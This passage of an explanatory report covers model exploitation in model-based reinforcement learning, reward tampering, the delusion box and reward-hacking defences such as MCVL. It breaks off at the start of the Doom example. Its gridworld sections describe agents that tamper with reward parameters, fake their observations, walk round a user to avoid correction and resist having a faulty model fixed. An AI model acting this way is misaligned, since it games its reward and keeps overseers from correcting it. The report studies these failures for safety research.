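# How planners exploit errors in learned world models

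## What it means to plan inside a learned model

Model-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot arm, learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to choose among them. The learned predictor is called a world model. To choose an action, the agent scores many predicted futures and acts on the best one. Every learned predictor makes mistakes, and a search for the highest score tends to select a future where those mistakes raise the score. The resulting plan does badly in the world despite its high predicted score, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

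The terms below follow *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020), and are illustrated with a standard test problem, a cart with a pole balanced on top. The state describes the situation at one moment, in this case the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. An action is what the agent does next, such as pushing the cart sideways with some strength. The dynamics are the rules by which actions change the state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. It could give a higher number the closer the cart is to its target, and a large penalty for dropping the pole. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and the aim is to find one that collects as much reward as possible.

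The agent adds up rewards over time as a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead still matter, is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. A value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s under a given policy.

One way to estimate V is to average the returns from many complete episodes, but this is slow and noisy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual shortcut. After a single step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′). This is called bootstrapping because the target contains another estimate, V(s′). It needs much less data, but it also passes errors backwards, because an inflated value at s′ inflates the value of every state that leads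 there.

### The world model and its training

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In reinforcement learning, the term now usually covers two learned parts. The transition part predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the reward head predicts the reward. Some world models have no reward head, so the planner needs another score, such as the distance between the predicted outcome and a picture of the goal.

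Predicting every pixel of an agent's camera images takes a lot of computation, so many systems compress each image into a latent state, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and predict future latent states instead.

The model learns by ordinary supervised learning from recorded transitions, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It predicts the next state, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to reduce the prediction error. To look further ahead, the planner repeatedly feeds the model's output back in as its next input. The resulting sequence is called an imagined rollout, and generating it requires no interaction with the real environment.

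Low prediction error does not guarantee good plans. Murphy points out that a model of limited capacity may use it on background pixels, which fill most of the image, rather than on a small moving object that the task depends on. Researchers call this objective mismatch. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) isolated the effect by adding noise to different parts of a model's predictions. The imagined path still matched the true one exactly when the noise was in features irrelevant to the decision, but noise in relevant features made the imagined paths spread out, more widely as the noise grew.

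### Searching now or training beforehand

An agent can use its model when it chooses an action, or earlier, to improve a policy while it is not acting. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the first decision-time planning and the second background planning.

The most common decision-time search in robotics is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes. CEM keeps a bell curve for each action in the sequence. It samples many sequences from these curves, runs each through the world model, and keeps the few with the best scores, called the elites. It then moves and narrows the curves to fit the elites and samples again. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent executes the average sequence. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a planner of this kind on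 PushT, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. The planner draws 300 sequences per round, keeps 10 and runs 30 rounds, so each plan requires 9,000 model evaluations.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is closely related to CEM. In its basic form, it averages all samples with weights that rise exponentially with the score, instead of discarding those below a cutoff as CEM does. This makes its updates smoother.

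Tree search is more natural for board games and other problems with a limited set of actions. The planner branches on each possible move and extends the promising branches furthest. A fourth option is available because most world models are neural networks, which let the planner calculate how the score would change if each action changed slightly. The planner starts with random actions and adjusts them to improve the score. This is similar to training a network, except that the planner adjusts the actions and keeps the network fixed.

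Background planning runs the search during training. The agent generates imagined rollouts under its current policy and changes the policy to make actions with high predicted returns more likely. Dyna, an early system, mixed real and imagined experience in this way; Dreamer, a later line of agents, trains its policy on imagined rollouts. The finished policy can act without searching, but it has still been optimised against the model over thousands of updates. For this reason, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treats the two uses together. In both, the model has to be accurate in the states the optimised behaviour leads to, which generally differ from those in the training data, so this report uses "planner" for both.

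Decision-time planners can limit the effect of model errors by replanning, which an agent committed to a single long plan cannot do. In model predictive control, the agent plans a sequence of actions, executes only the first, observes the resulting state and plans again. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) uses MPPI this way at every step. Each new observation removes the prediction error that has built up so far. However, replanning cannot undo an action already taken, and it does not help if the model is wrong about the first step.

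How much replanning helps depends on the task. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compared frequent replanning, using a small search of 1,920 sequences per episode, with a single plan from a search over 9,000. In PointMaze, a navigation task, replanning succeeded in 89.6% of episodes and the single plan in 77.1%. In PushT, replanning succeeded in 36.1% and the single plan in 67.4%. In a separate PushT run where both methods had the same total search, the single plan still did better, succeeding in 70 of 144 episodes compared with 52 for replanning.

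### Errors that grow along the rollout

Model exploitation begins when prediction errors build up. The model is trained on real states, but from the second imagined step onwards it has to predict from states it predicted itself. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes how small one-step errors can grow in this way until the long prediction is useless.

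Suppose that every prediction adds an error of size e, and that each step also multiplies the existing error by L. After H steps the total error can reach e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)). If L is 1, this is 30e after 30 steps. If L is 1.1, it is about 16e after 10 steps and 164e after 30. If L is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10e, because each step shrinks the earlier errors. For a pole balanced upright, L is greater than 1, since a small error in its angle grows as the pole tips. In practice e usually grows too, because predictions get worse as the imagined state drifts away from the training data.

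One remedy is to train the model on longer sequences. Asadi and colleagues built a model that directly predicts the outcome of a whole action sequence, while *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) keeps the one-step model but penalises its errors at several horizons at once. Another remedy is to keep rollouts short and start them from real recorded states, an approach Levine and colleagues call intuitively natural.

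Plans so consistently do worse than predicted because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, which favors plans whose scores the model's errors have raised. Compounding alone does not explain this bias, since an error can lower a plan's score as easily as raise it, and the two effects would roughly balance for a plan picked at random.

### Why the highest score is too high

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, in the context of decision analysis, where managers rank projects by estimated value. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen project's estimate will on average be too high, because overestimating a project's value makes it more likely to be chosen.

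In the extreme case, all plans are equally good and each score is the true value plus an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The planner picks the plan with the highest score, and its lead over the others is entirely due to error. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the average of the largest of n such errors, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. Jia and colleagues use a cruder expression, σ√(2 ln n) for errors of standard deviation σ, which somewhat overestimates this average.

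| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner | Cruder expression, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 9,000 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

The overrating grows slowly with the number of plans and in direct proportion to the size of the errors, so halving the model's error does far more good than cutting the search tenfold. (The last row is only a rough guide to CEM with 9,000 evaluations, because CEM draws each round around the survivors of the last and its samples are not independent.)

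In this example the chosen plan does worse than predicted, but the planner loses nothing, because any other plan would have done equally well. When plans differ in true value, errors are less likely to determine which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their article's figures, confirmed that the average shortfall from the predicted value shrinks as the true values move apart. Jia and colleagues bound the actual loss. If errors are independent of true quality and the set of candidates is fixed in advance, the chosen plan is on average worse than the best available one by at most 2σ√(2 ln n). A wide search is safe when errors are small compared with the differences between plans, and on some tasks Jia and colleagues traced most failures to too little search.

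Real model errors are small where training data are plentiful and large where data are scarce, which breaks the assumption of equal, independent noise. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 plans stay on familiar ground, each truly worth 1, with errors of standard deviation 0.1. The other 10 lead into unfamiliar territory, each truly worth 0, with errors of standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 1.3 among the familiar plans and about 1.5 on average among the unfamiliar ones. The planner therefore picks a worthless plan roughly six times in ten, even though 99% of its options are good and the model has no bias towards either group.

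Errors are also correlated across similar plans. If a model omits a wall, every plan that runs through the wall looks better than it is, and a search that refines its best candidates will concentrate on those plans. Errors are correlated within a single rollout too. A smooth model that errs in one direction at one step will probably err in the same direction at the next, so the errors add up, whereas independent errors would partly cancel.

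Gradient search can follow such errors directly. *CriticJEPA* (2026) writes the predicted cost of a plan as its true cost minus the model's optimism about it. Any change of actions that lowers the predicted cost must lower the true cost or raise the optimism, and the optimiser does not distinguish between the two. Over 720 planning situations, the predicted error kept falling during optimisation while the optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Sampling does not avoid the problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved.

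Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards its prior expectation and adjusts less reliable estimates more strongly. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, this corrects for the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking. It changes the choice only when the planner can tell which estimates are less reliable.

Planning inside a learned model involves two kinds of uncertainty. One is randomness in the environment. A model of a fair coin cannot predict the next toss, however much data it is trained on, but it can learn the odds exactly, and a score that averages over them will be right. The other kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. For example, a model may predict a definite outcome for a corridor that the robot has never entered, and be badly wrong. Planners exploit this second kind. A planner that avoided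 all variability would reject risks worth taking and might still send the robot into the corridor, because the model predicts a definite outcome there. Most defences in use therefore try to measure epistemic uncertainty separately, often by training several models and checking where they disagree.

### From "model bias" to "model exploitation"

Jeff Schneider, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the problem and a defence in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996). The task was to move a simulated cart to a target as fast as possible without dropping its pole. Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points from a simple, slow controller, then computed the best policy assuming the model was correct. The policy worked from 12 units away but dropped the pole from further out, because the best path according to the model ran through pole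 angles and speeds far from any in the data.

Schneider then had the planner average over the model's uncertainty about each next state, so that it accounted for the risk of a heavy penalty on paths through unknown regions. Starting 17 units away, this planner reached the target with a total penalty of 12,393. After each run, Schneider added the new data to the model, and the total fell to 7,114 on the second trial and 6,270 on the third. The pole stayed up throughout. Schneider considered it at least as important for a model to show high uncertainty where it has no data as to interpolate well where it has plenty.

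"Exploiting" in Schneider's title refers to the engineer, who makes use of the uncertainty estimates. Later papers applied the word to policies instead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recounts how reinforcement learning adopted the terms "model bias" and "compounding error" from control theory in the early 2010s, and how, after deep learning made learned models popular, Kurutach and colleagues (2018) and others described policies that exploit the regions where a model is uncertain. The phrase "model exploitation" became standard after work by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. A related literature calls much the same thing planner overfitting, and roboticists encounter it as the sim-to-real gap when a controller tuned in a simulator fails on hardware. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proposes a formal definition of model exploitation,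 based on whether two policies ever rank in opposite orders in the model and the real environment.

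## Scoring imagined futures as a defence against reward tampering

A reinforcement-learning agent gets its reward from a physical process, usually a computer program that reads sensor data and outputs a number. If the agent can alter that program or its inputs, doing so may earn it more reward than doing the task. AI safety researchers call this reward tampering. In one proposed defence, the agent uses a world model to predict where each plan would lead, then scores the predicted states with its current reward function, so a plan gains nothing by changing the reward function later. However, the agent's behaviour then depends on the accuracy of its predictions, which exposes it to model exploitation.

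### A reward function within reach

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the problem with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and the board has a goal area. Two special cells hold the parameters of the reward function, Θ_rock and Θ_diamond. At every step the agent receives

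R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended parameter values are Θ_diamond = +1 and Θ_rock = −1. Both parameters start with the opposite sign. If the agent walks over the user's cell, both take their intended values. If it steps on a parameter's own cell, that parameter flips its sign.

The board holds one diamond and two rocks. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step if it passes the user and then delivers only the diamond, and 3 per step if it walks round the user, flips the diamond parameter and delivers all three objects. By the user's standard, the second result is worth 1 − 2 = −1 per step, which is worse than an empty goal area. A standard agent maximises the reward it receives, so it does best by setting both parameters to +1 and delivering all three objects.

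### Fixing the reward function at the moment of planning

At time k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m),

where S_t is the state at time t, Θ_t stands for the reward parameters in force at that time, and m is the last step. Current-reward-function optimisation replaces every later Θ_t with Θ_k, the parameters in force when the agent makes the plan:

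R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k).

The agent can no longer learn from the rewards it receives, because those rewards would come from the later parameters. It has to simulate future states and score them itself. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that defines their goal.

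In the gridworld, the starting parameters reward rocks (+1) and penalise diamonds (−1). The tampering plan that scored 3 per step now scores 2 − 1 = 1, because the calculation uses the starting parameters instead of the flipped one. Delivering only the two rocks scores 2, so the agent no longer gains by flipping the parameter.

The parameters may still change later, and the agent will then act on the new ones. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs by whether the agent accounts for this when it plans.

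One design predicts how its own later behaviour will change. If it passes the user, the user will correct its mistaken reward function, and it will then deliver the diamond and leave the rocks, which its present parameters score at −1. If it avoids the user, it will deliver the two rocks, for a score of 2. It therefore walks round the user and gathers rocks, avoiding the correction without tampering with the parameter cells.

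The other design plans as if it would keep using its current parameters whatever happened. It predicts two delivered rocks whether or not it passes the user, so it has no reason to take a detour. It walks past the user, receives the correction, and from the next step plans with the corrected parameters and gathers the diamond as intended. The drawback is that such an agent can act inconsistently over time. For example, it might spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then spend more steps clearing them out.

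The better design depends on which danger is more likely. An agent that considers future changes to its reward function protects it from accidents, but also from changes by its user. An agent that ignores future changes accepts corrections but does nothing to prevent accidental corruption, and it is simpler to build because it does not have to predict future reward parameters.

Both results assume that the reward function does not affect the world directly. If other agents can read it, for example, altering it might persuade them to cooperate, which would give the agent a reason to tamper. They also assume that the score of a simulated state depends only on that state, not on the parameters in force at that moment. The design that considers future changes further requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world will respond to actions. Otherwise the agent might tamper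 to learn from the user's reaction.

### The delusion box

An agent that leaves its reward function alone can still falsify the function's input. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that gives an agent control over its own observations, and showed that reinforcement-learning agents would choose to use it. Everitt and colleagues added a small version to the gridworld. The agent sees only four cells near it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Visiting a special cell lets the agent add a fake diamond to its view, like taping a picture of one to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four visible cells with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

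Fixing the reward function at Θ_k does not prevent this. A planner that predicts camera images and scores them with its current reward function will still choose the fake diamonds. Its prediction will be right, because the images will be full of what look like diamonds.

Bill Hibbard's answer was to define the goal over the agent's model of the world instead of over its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares this with his own reasons for not taking methamphetamine. His world model predicts that the drug would change his motives until he stopped valuing his health and his marriage, and he judges that future by what he cares about now. In the gridworld, the agent's first views are accurate, and it can later remove the fake pictures. Keeping track of where the real diamonds are therefore helps a model trained to predict future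 observations, and a reward function computed from this internal record can ignore the pictures on the lens.

Everitt and colleagues give two examples of the internal record: a probability distribution over hidden states and the internal state of a recurrent neural network. The network's internal state is a latent state in the sense used for modern world models, so a reward head that scores latent states has roughly the structure Hibbard proposed.

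The reward function must also interpret the record correctly. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two situations as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function fitted to the first model would reward the opposite behaviour when used with the second. If the reward function misinterprets some internal states, the agent can score well by getting into those states.

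Hibbard acknowledged that the proposal requires an accurate model, but considered inaccurate models a simpler kind of failure than tampering. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. That mistake is accidental, whereas a planner's search favours mistakes that raise the score.

### Where the weak point goes

Suppose all these measures are in place. The planner holds the reward function fixed and scores predicted states Ŝ_t instead of observations. If S_t are the states that would really follow and R* is the reward the user intends, then the predicted score of a plan exceeds its true worth by the sum, over all steps, of

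[R(Ŝ_t; Θ_k) − R(S_t; Θ_k)] + [R(S_t; Θ_k) − R*(S_t)].

The first bracket is zero if the model predicts the states correctly. The second is zero if the reward function correctly scores the states the plan would actually reach. Tampering no longer appears in the formula, but the planner can exploit any error in the model or the reward function.

For example, suppose the gridworld's reward function is now correct, with +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, and 20 steps remain. The agent has learned its transition model from recorded moves that include very few pushes of a rock against the north wall, and the model wrongly predicts that such a push turns the rock into a diamond. The agent can deliver the real diamond by step 6, one rock by step 10 and the other by step 14, pushing each rock against the wall on the way. Each object earns its reward on every step after its delivery.

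| Plan | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 14 | 14 |
| Deliver the diamond and one "converted" rock | 24 | 4 |
| Deliver the diamond and both "converted" rocks | 30 | −2 |

The planner chooses the last plan and delivers two rocks that it predicted would be diamonds. It never touches a parameter cell and has no incentive to. Replanning after every step would help somewhat, because the agent would see that the rock was still a rock before delivering it. But unless the model also learns from the failure, it will predict that another push will work, and the agent may keep pushing rocks against the wall for as long as the predicted reward makes another push worthwhile. The same kind of error could even reintroduce tampering. If the model wrongly predicted that stepping on a parameter cell would turn a rock into a diamond, the agent would step there to get the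 imagined diamond and change its reward function as a side effect.

An agent that considers future changes may also resist having its model corrected. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model when its reward function takes its beliefs as input. In the example, keeping the faulty model leads to a predicted total of 30. With a corrected model, the agent would deliver only the real diamond, which the faulty model scores at 14, so the correction looks like a loss of 16. The forum post *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* similarly concludes that an agent judges updates to its world model by goals defined on the current one. A design that ignores future changes avoids this incentive.

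The formal guarantee does not cover these failures because it concerns incentives. It shows which parts of the world an agent could gain by influencing, given the real causal links between them, so it leaves out links that exist only in a faulty model. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that concerns about adversarial inputs to an imperfect system "do not show up prominently" when one analyses the incentives of a rational agent.

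### When the reward function is learned too

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, propose training a reward model on human feedback and having an agent optimise it. They endorse scoring future outcomes with the current reward model as a principled solution to tampering. They also say planning with a reward model requires it to be accurate "off-policy", meaning on states the agent has never visited.

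This condition is hard to meet far from the training data, and Leike and colleagues say it is unclear what a principled solution would be. Many neural networks extrapolate linearly far from their data, so the estimated reward can approach plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs, and the planner can exploit this if the estimate rises in even one direction.

Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment that shows the effect without any world model. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Users who give feedback during training can correct such loopholes when the agent finds them. But a planner searching in imagination can find loopholes in states the agent has not yet visited, before anyone has had a chance to give feedback. Leike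 and colleagues suggest that the agent could also show users imagined outcomes and ask for their judgement in advance, though this helps only if the outcomes are realistic enough to judge.

Many reward heads, including Dreamer's, learn from the rewards the agent has recorded, so tampering can still affect their predictions through the training data. Suppose the head's input includes the objects on the board but not the parameter cells, and that a rock in the goal area is recorded with a reward of −1 in normal episodes and +1 in episodes with tampering. A head fitted by least squares predicts the average, 2p − 1, where p is the share of these records with tampering. At 10% it predicts −0.8, which still discourages the planner from delivering rocks. At 60% it predicts +0.2, and the planner starts delivering them.

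If the latent state also records the parameter cells, a much smaller share of tampered data may be enough to defeat the defence. The reward head can then fit every record by learning that a rock is worth +1 whenever its parameter is +1. To maximise predicted reward, the planner now flips the parameter, as would the standard agent that the defence was meant to replace. The guarantee fails because it assumes that the score does not depend on later parameters, and the learned score does. Scoring imagined futures therefore removes the incentive to tamper only if the reward function comes from a source the agent cannot tamper with, or if the agent keeps corrupted rewards out of its training data.

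### Screening experience before learning from it

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built an agent designed to keep such rewards out. They define reward hacking, a wider term than tampering, as a change of policy that raises the observed return while lowering the intended one. Model exploitation can be formally reduced to reward hacking. Their method, MCVL, wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm that stores past transitions in a memory called a replay buffer. It uses simulated futures to decide which new transitions may enter the buffer.

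When the agent receives a reward close to what its learned reward model predicted, it stores the transition without further checks. When the reward is surprising, the agent makes two copies of its networks and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without it. It then runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and scores each run of n steps as

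R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(n−1)R̂(s_{n−1}, a_{n−1}) + γ^n Q̂(s_n, a_n),

where R̂ is the learned reward model and Q̂ estimates the return from the last state and action onwards. Both stay frozen at their current values during the comparison. If the policy trained with the new transition scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the transition. If it scores worse, the agent discards the transition and the episode starts again. A switch that makes rocks pay +10, for example, leads to a policy that pushes rocks, and a reward model trained before the agent found the switch scores that policy badly.

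Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for this rule. Suppose the estimated score of each policy is within ε of its true intended return. The agent then rejects any transition that would reduce the true return by more than 2ε compared with leaving it out, because the policy that learns from it would have a lower estimated score even if both errors were in its favour. For the same reason, the agent accepts any transition that would improve the true return by more than 2ε.

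The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. If the simulated runs use the true dynamics, ε is at most

ε_R(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) + γ^n ε_Q,

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value estimate over all states and actions. Most of the gridworld experiments used γ = 0.95 and n = 30, which gives about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. Rewards there ranged from −1 to 1, so no return could lie outside −20 to 20. If the reward model is wrong by 1 in even a single state, the margin 2ε can exceed 31 from that error alone, and the guarantee then says almost nothing. Opryshko and colleagues expect much smaller margins in practice, because the two policies share most of the same errors and these largely cancel in the comparison. The bound still shows how strongly the result depends on a reward model that is right everywhere the policies might go, which is the condition Leike and colleagues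 stated.

### How well the screening worked

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and on three tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot control. In the robot tasks, they added faulty rewards that an agent could exploit. A simulated arm received a one-off bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps, as if pressing a hidden button, and a four-legged robot received extra reward when hard impacts at speed disrupted its sensors.

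Before learning freely, each agent trained on a starting set of transitions that contained no hacking. For the gridworlds, these came from a version with the loophole removed, and for the robot tasks, from random movements, which almost never triggered the bonus. The ordinary learning algorithms then learned to hack. On all seven tasks, MCVL performed about as well on the intended reward as an agent trained directly on it. On the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary algorithm.

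A simpler baseline did nearly as well. It froze the reward model after the initial training, let the agent keep learning from the frozen model's rewards, and accepted every transition. This is close to the simplest form of current-reward-function optimisation, and it matched the agent trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. But in Absent Supervisor, a gridworld with a shortcut that reduces the agent's reward only while a supervisor is present, nine of the baseline's ten runs ended below the worst run of the agent trained on the intended reward. In one run with the four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

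Opryshko and colleagues generally scored the competing policies using the environment's true dynamics, so most of these tests leave out errors in the transition model. They tried learned dynamics only in Box Moving, a gridworld in which an agent steps up or down onto arrows that move a box. There, they replaced the environment during scoring with a network trained on 50 episodes of random exploration, and the result was as good as with the true dynamics. The method needs the model only to rank the two policies correctly, so moderate errors may do little harm. But random exploration probably covers most of an environment this small.

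The comparison also gives the agent little opportunity to exploit the model's errors. If two policies are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the higher score is on average about 0.56 standard deviations too high, compared with 3.8 for the best of 9,000 plans. The agent makes many such comparisons during training, but none involves searching thousands of action sequences for the one its dynamics model rates highest. Success in Box Moving is therefore weak evidence of how well a planner would do with the same learned model.

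In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a transition model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. The agent's task is to water tomatoes, and stepping onto a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. With a model that predicted these appearances, the bucket would have scored highly. Opryshko and colleagues compare using the supplied model to being in virtual reality and still knowing where you are standing. Hibbard's proposal requires this kind of model, but the agent did not have to learn it in this experiment.

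Screening was also less reliable when the full environment differed more from the one used for initial training. In Absent Supervisor, raising the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only the visuals, but it made detection less consistent because it caused errors in the reward model's predictions. MCVL also can't reject a loophole that the reward model already values. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and collect boosts instead of following the course. If the reward model had learned to value boosts, the screening would not have rejected this behaviour.

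### Should an agent maximise its own evaluations?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the design itself is the problem. Turner considers an agent whose only aim is to find the plan that some evaluator rates most highly. The evaluator might be a simulated human or a procedure that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and no realistic evaluator judges all of them correctly. A search over the whole space will therefore find plans that fool the evaluator, and a more capable search will find worse ones. Turner distinguishes this problem from tampering, since it arises even if the evaluator exists only inside the agent's model and judges simulated futures directly.

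Turner imagines two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One values hard work, while the other wants to choose whatever his model of his mother would rate most highly. At first they behave alike. As the second child becomes more capable, he discovers that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so his model of her gives better ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. Eventually he finds a meaningless string of symbols that the model gives an enormous score. Turner concludes that designers should avoid systems in which one part tries to fool another, and should aim for agents like the first child, whose values guide which plans they consider. Such an agent may still compare a few plans and pick the best, but it does not look for errors in its own judgement.

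Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI systems might work, replied that human brains do roughly the same thing when they choose plans by an internal evaluation, and doubted that anyone could build a capable general AI without it. Byrnes later separated two claims that he thought Turner had conflated. The first is that an agent carries out the plans its evaluator rates highly, which is true of almost any agent. The second is that the agent plans to obtain a high rating, as a hedonist does whatever will produce pleasant feelings. Byrnes thought the second kind of agent was the dangerous one, and Turner replied that he could find no real disagreement.

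The distinction matters less for the planners described here. A search such as CEM has no concept of ratings and does not aim at them in Byrnes's sense, but it still selects overrated plans. Replacing the agent's motive would not prevent this, though changing how many plans it compares or where they come from might.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that a search can exploit its evaluator's errors but asked what the alternative was. An agent has to get its values somehow, and that process can go wrong too. If trainers accidentally reward an agent for producing pictures of diamonds, it may come to value pictures, and a capable agent will then pursue them very effectively. Considering only two or three plans is not automatically safe either, since something must have selected those plans. Shah added that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent cannot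 find its errors, and that it could be given more than the finished plan, such as the reasoning behind it.

Turner replied that an agent with slightly wrong values may still do roughly what its designers hoped, whereas an evaluator that greatly overrates a single plan among exponentially many can ruin the result of an exhaustive search. Shah doubted that small errors in an agent's instilled values would do so little harm. Who is right depends on how large the errors are and how hard the agent searches for them, and neither side had measurements to settle it.

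Several commenters looked for ways to restrict the search. Wei Dai objected that an agent barred from parts of the plan space would still maximise over the rest, which may contain bad plans. Dai pointed to people who reason their way into destructive ideologies, although they consider far fewer plans than a computer could. Others suggested drawing plans from a generative model of plausible behaviour and favouring those with high ratings. One commenter worked out that this amounts to sampling in proportion to p(x)e^{U(x)}, where p(x) is the probability that the generative model produces plan x and U(x) is the plan's rating. Sampling this way maximises the average rating minus a penalty for departing from p.

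The penalty makes strange plans less likely to be chosen but doesn't rule them out. A plan with probability one in ten million needs a rating about 13.8 points higher than a plan with probability one in ten to be equally likely to be chosen, because ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. If the evaluator overrates the strange plan by more than that, it will still favour it. Another commenter proposed using several evaluators with different training and choosing plans that all of them rate well, but suspected that a superintelligent planner could still exploit them.

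## A Doom agent trained inside its own learned game

In the best-known case of model exploitation, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of one level of the shooter Doom, then ran it in the real game (*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, 2018). In this level, Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent can only move left, move right or stay still. Its score is the number of time steps it survives. A game lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute, and the level counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive games.

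### Three parts, trained in turn

The first part is an image encoder, which compresses each frame into a latent state of 64 numbers. The second is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It predicts the next latent state from the current one, the action and its memory. The third is the controller, which chooses the action.

The encoder and the recurrent model learned from 10,000 games played with random actions. A random player survives about 210 steps on average, so few of these games can have lasted close to the full 2,100 steps. The encoder also showed objective mismatch, reproducing the brick pattern on the side walls but often getting the number of monsters wrong.

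The recurrent model outputs a mixture of five Gaussians (bell curves with weights that add up to 1) rather than a single prediction. To generate a step, the program picks a curve at random according to the weights and draws the next latent state from it. Separate curves can represent separate events, such as a monster firing or not firing. The model also predicts the probability that the agent dies in the next frame, and the imagined game ends when this probability exceeds 50%. The model doesn't need a reward head because the score is the number of steps the agent survives.

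The 50% cutoff also creates a loophole. A controller that kept its predicted risk of death at 40% per step would never die in the imagined game, but a real risk of that size would kill it after 2.5 steps on average. Ha and Schmidhuber used the cutoff because deciding deaths at random made the imagined game less stable.

The controller is deliberately small. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and the total determines whether the agent moves left, stays or moves right. The inputs are the 64 numbers of the latent state and 1,024 numbers from the recurrent model's memory, so the controller has 1,088 parameters. The agent's other two parts have about 6.1 million between them.

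Ha and Schmidhuber searched for good weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that resembles CEM but samples controllers instead of action sequences. Each generation tried 64 controllers and scored them by their average survival time over 16 imagined games. Ha's guide to reproducing the work, *world models experiments* (2018), recommends about 200 generations. That amounts to 12,800 controllers and more than 200,000 imagined games, which gives the search many chances to find errors in the model.

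### The vanishing fireballs

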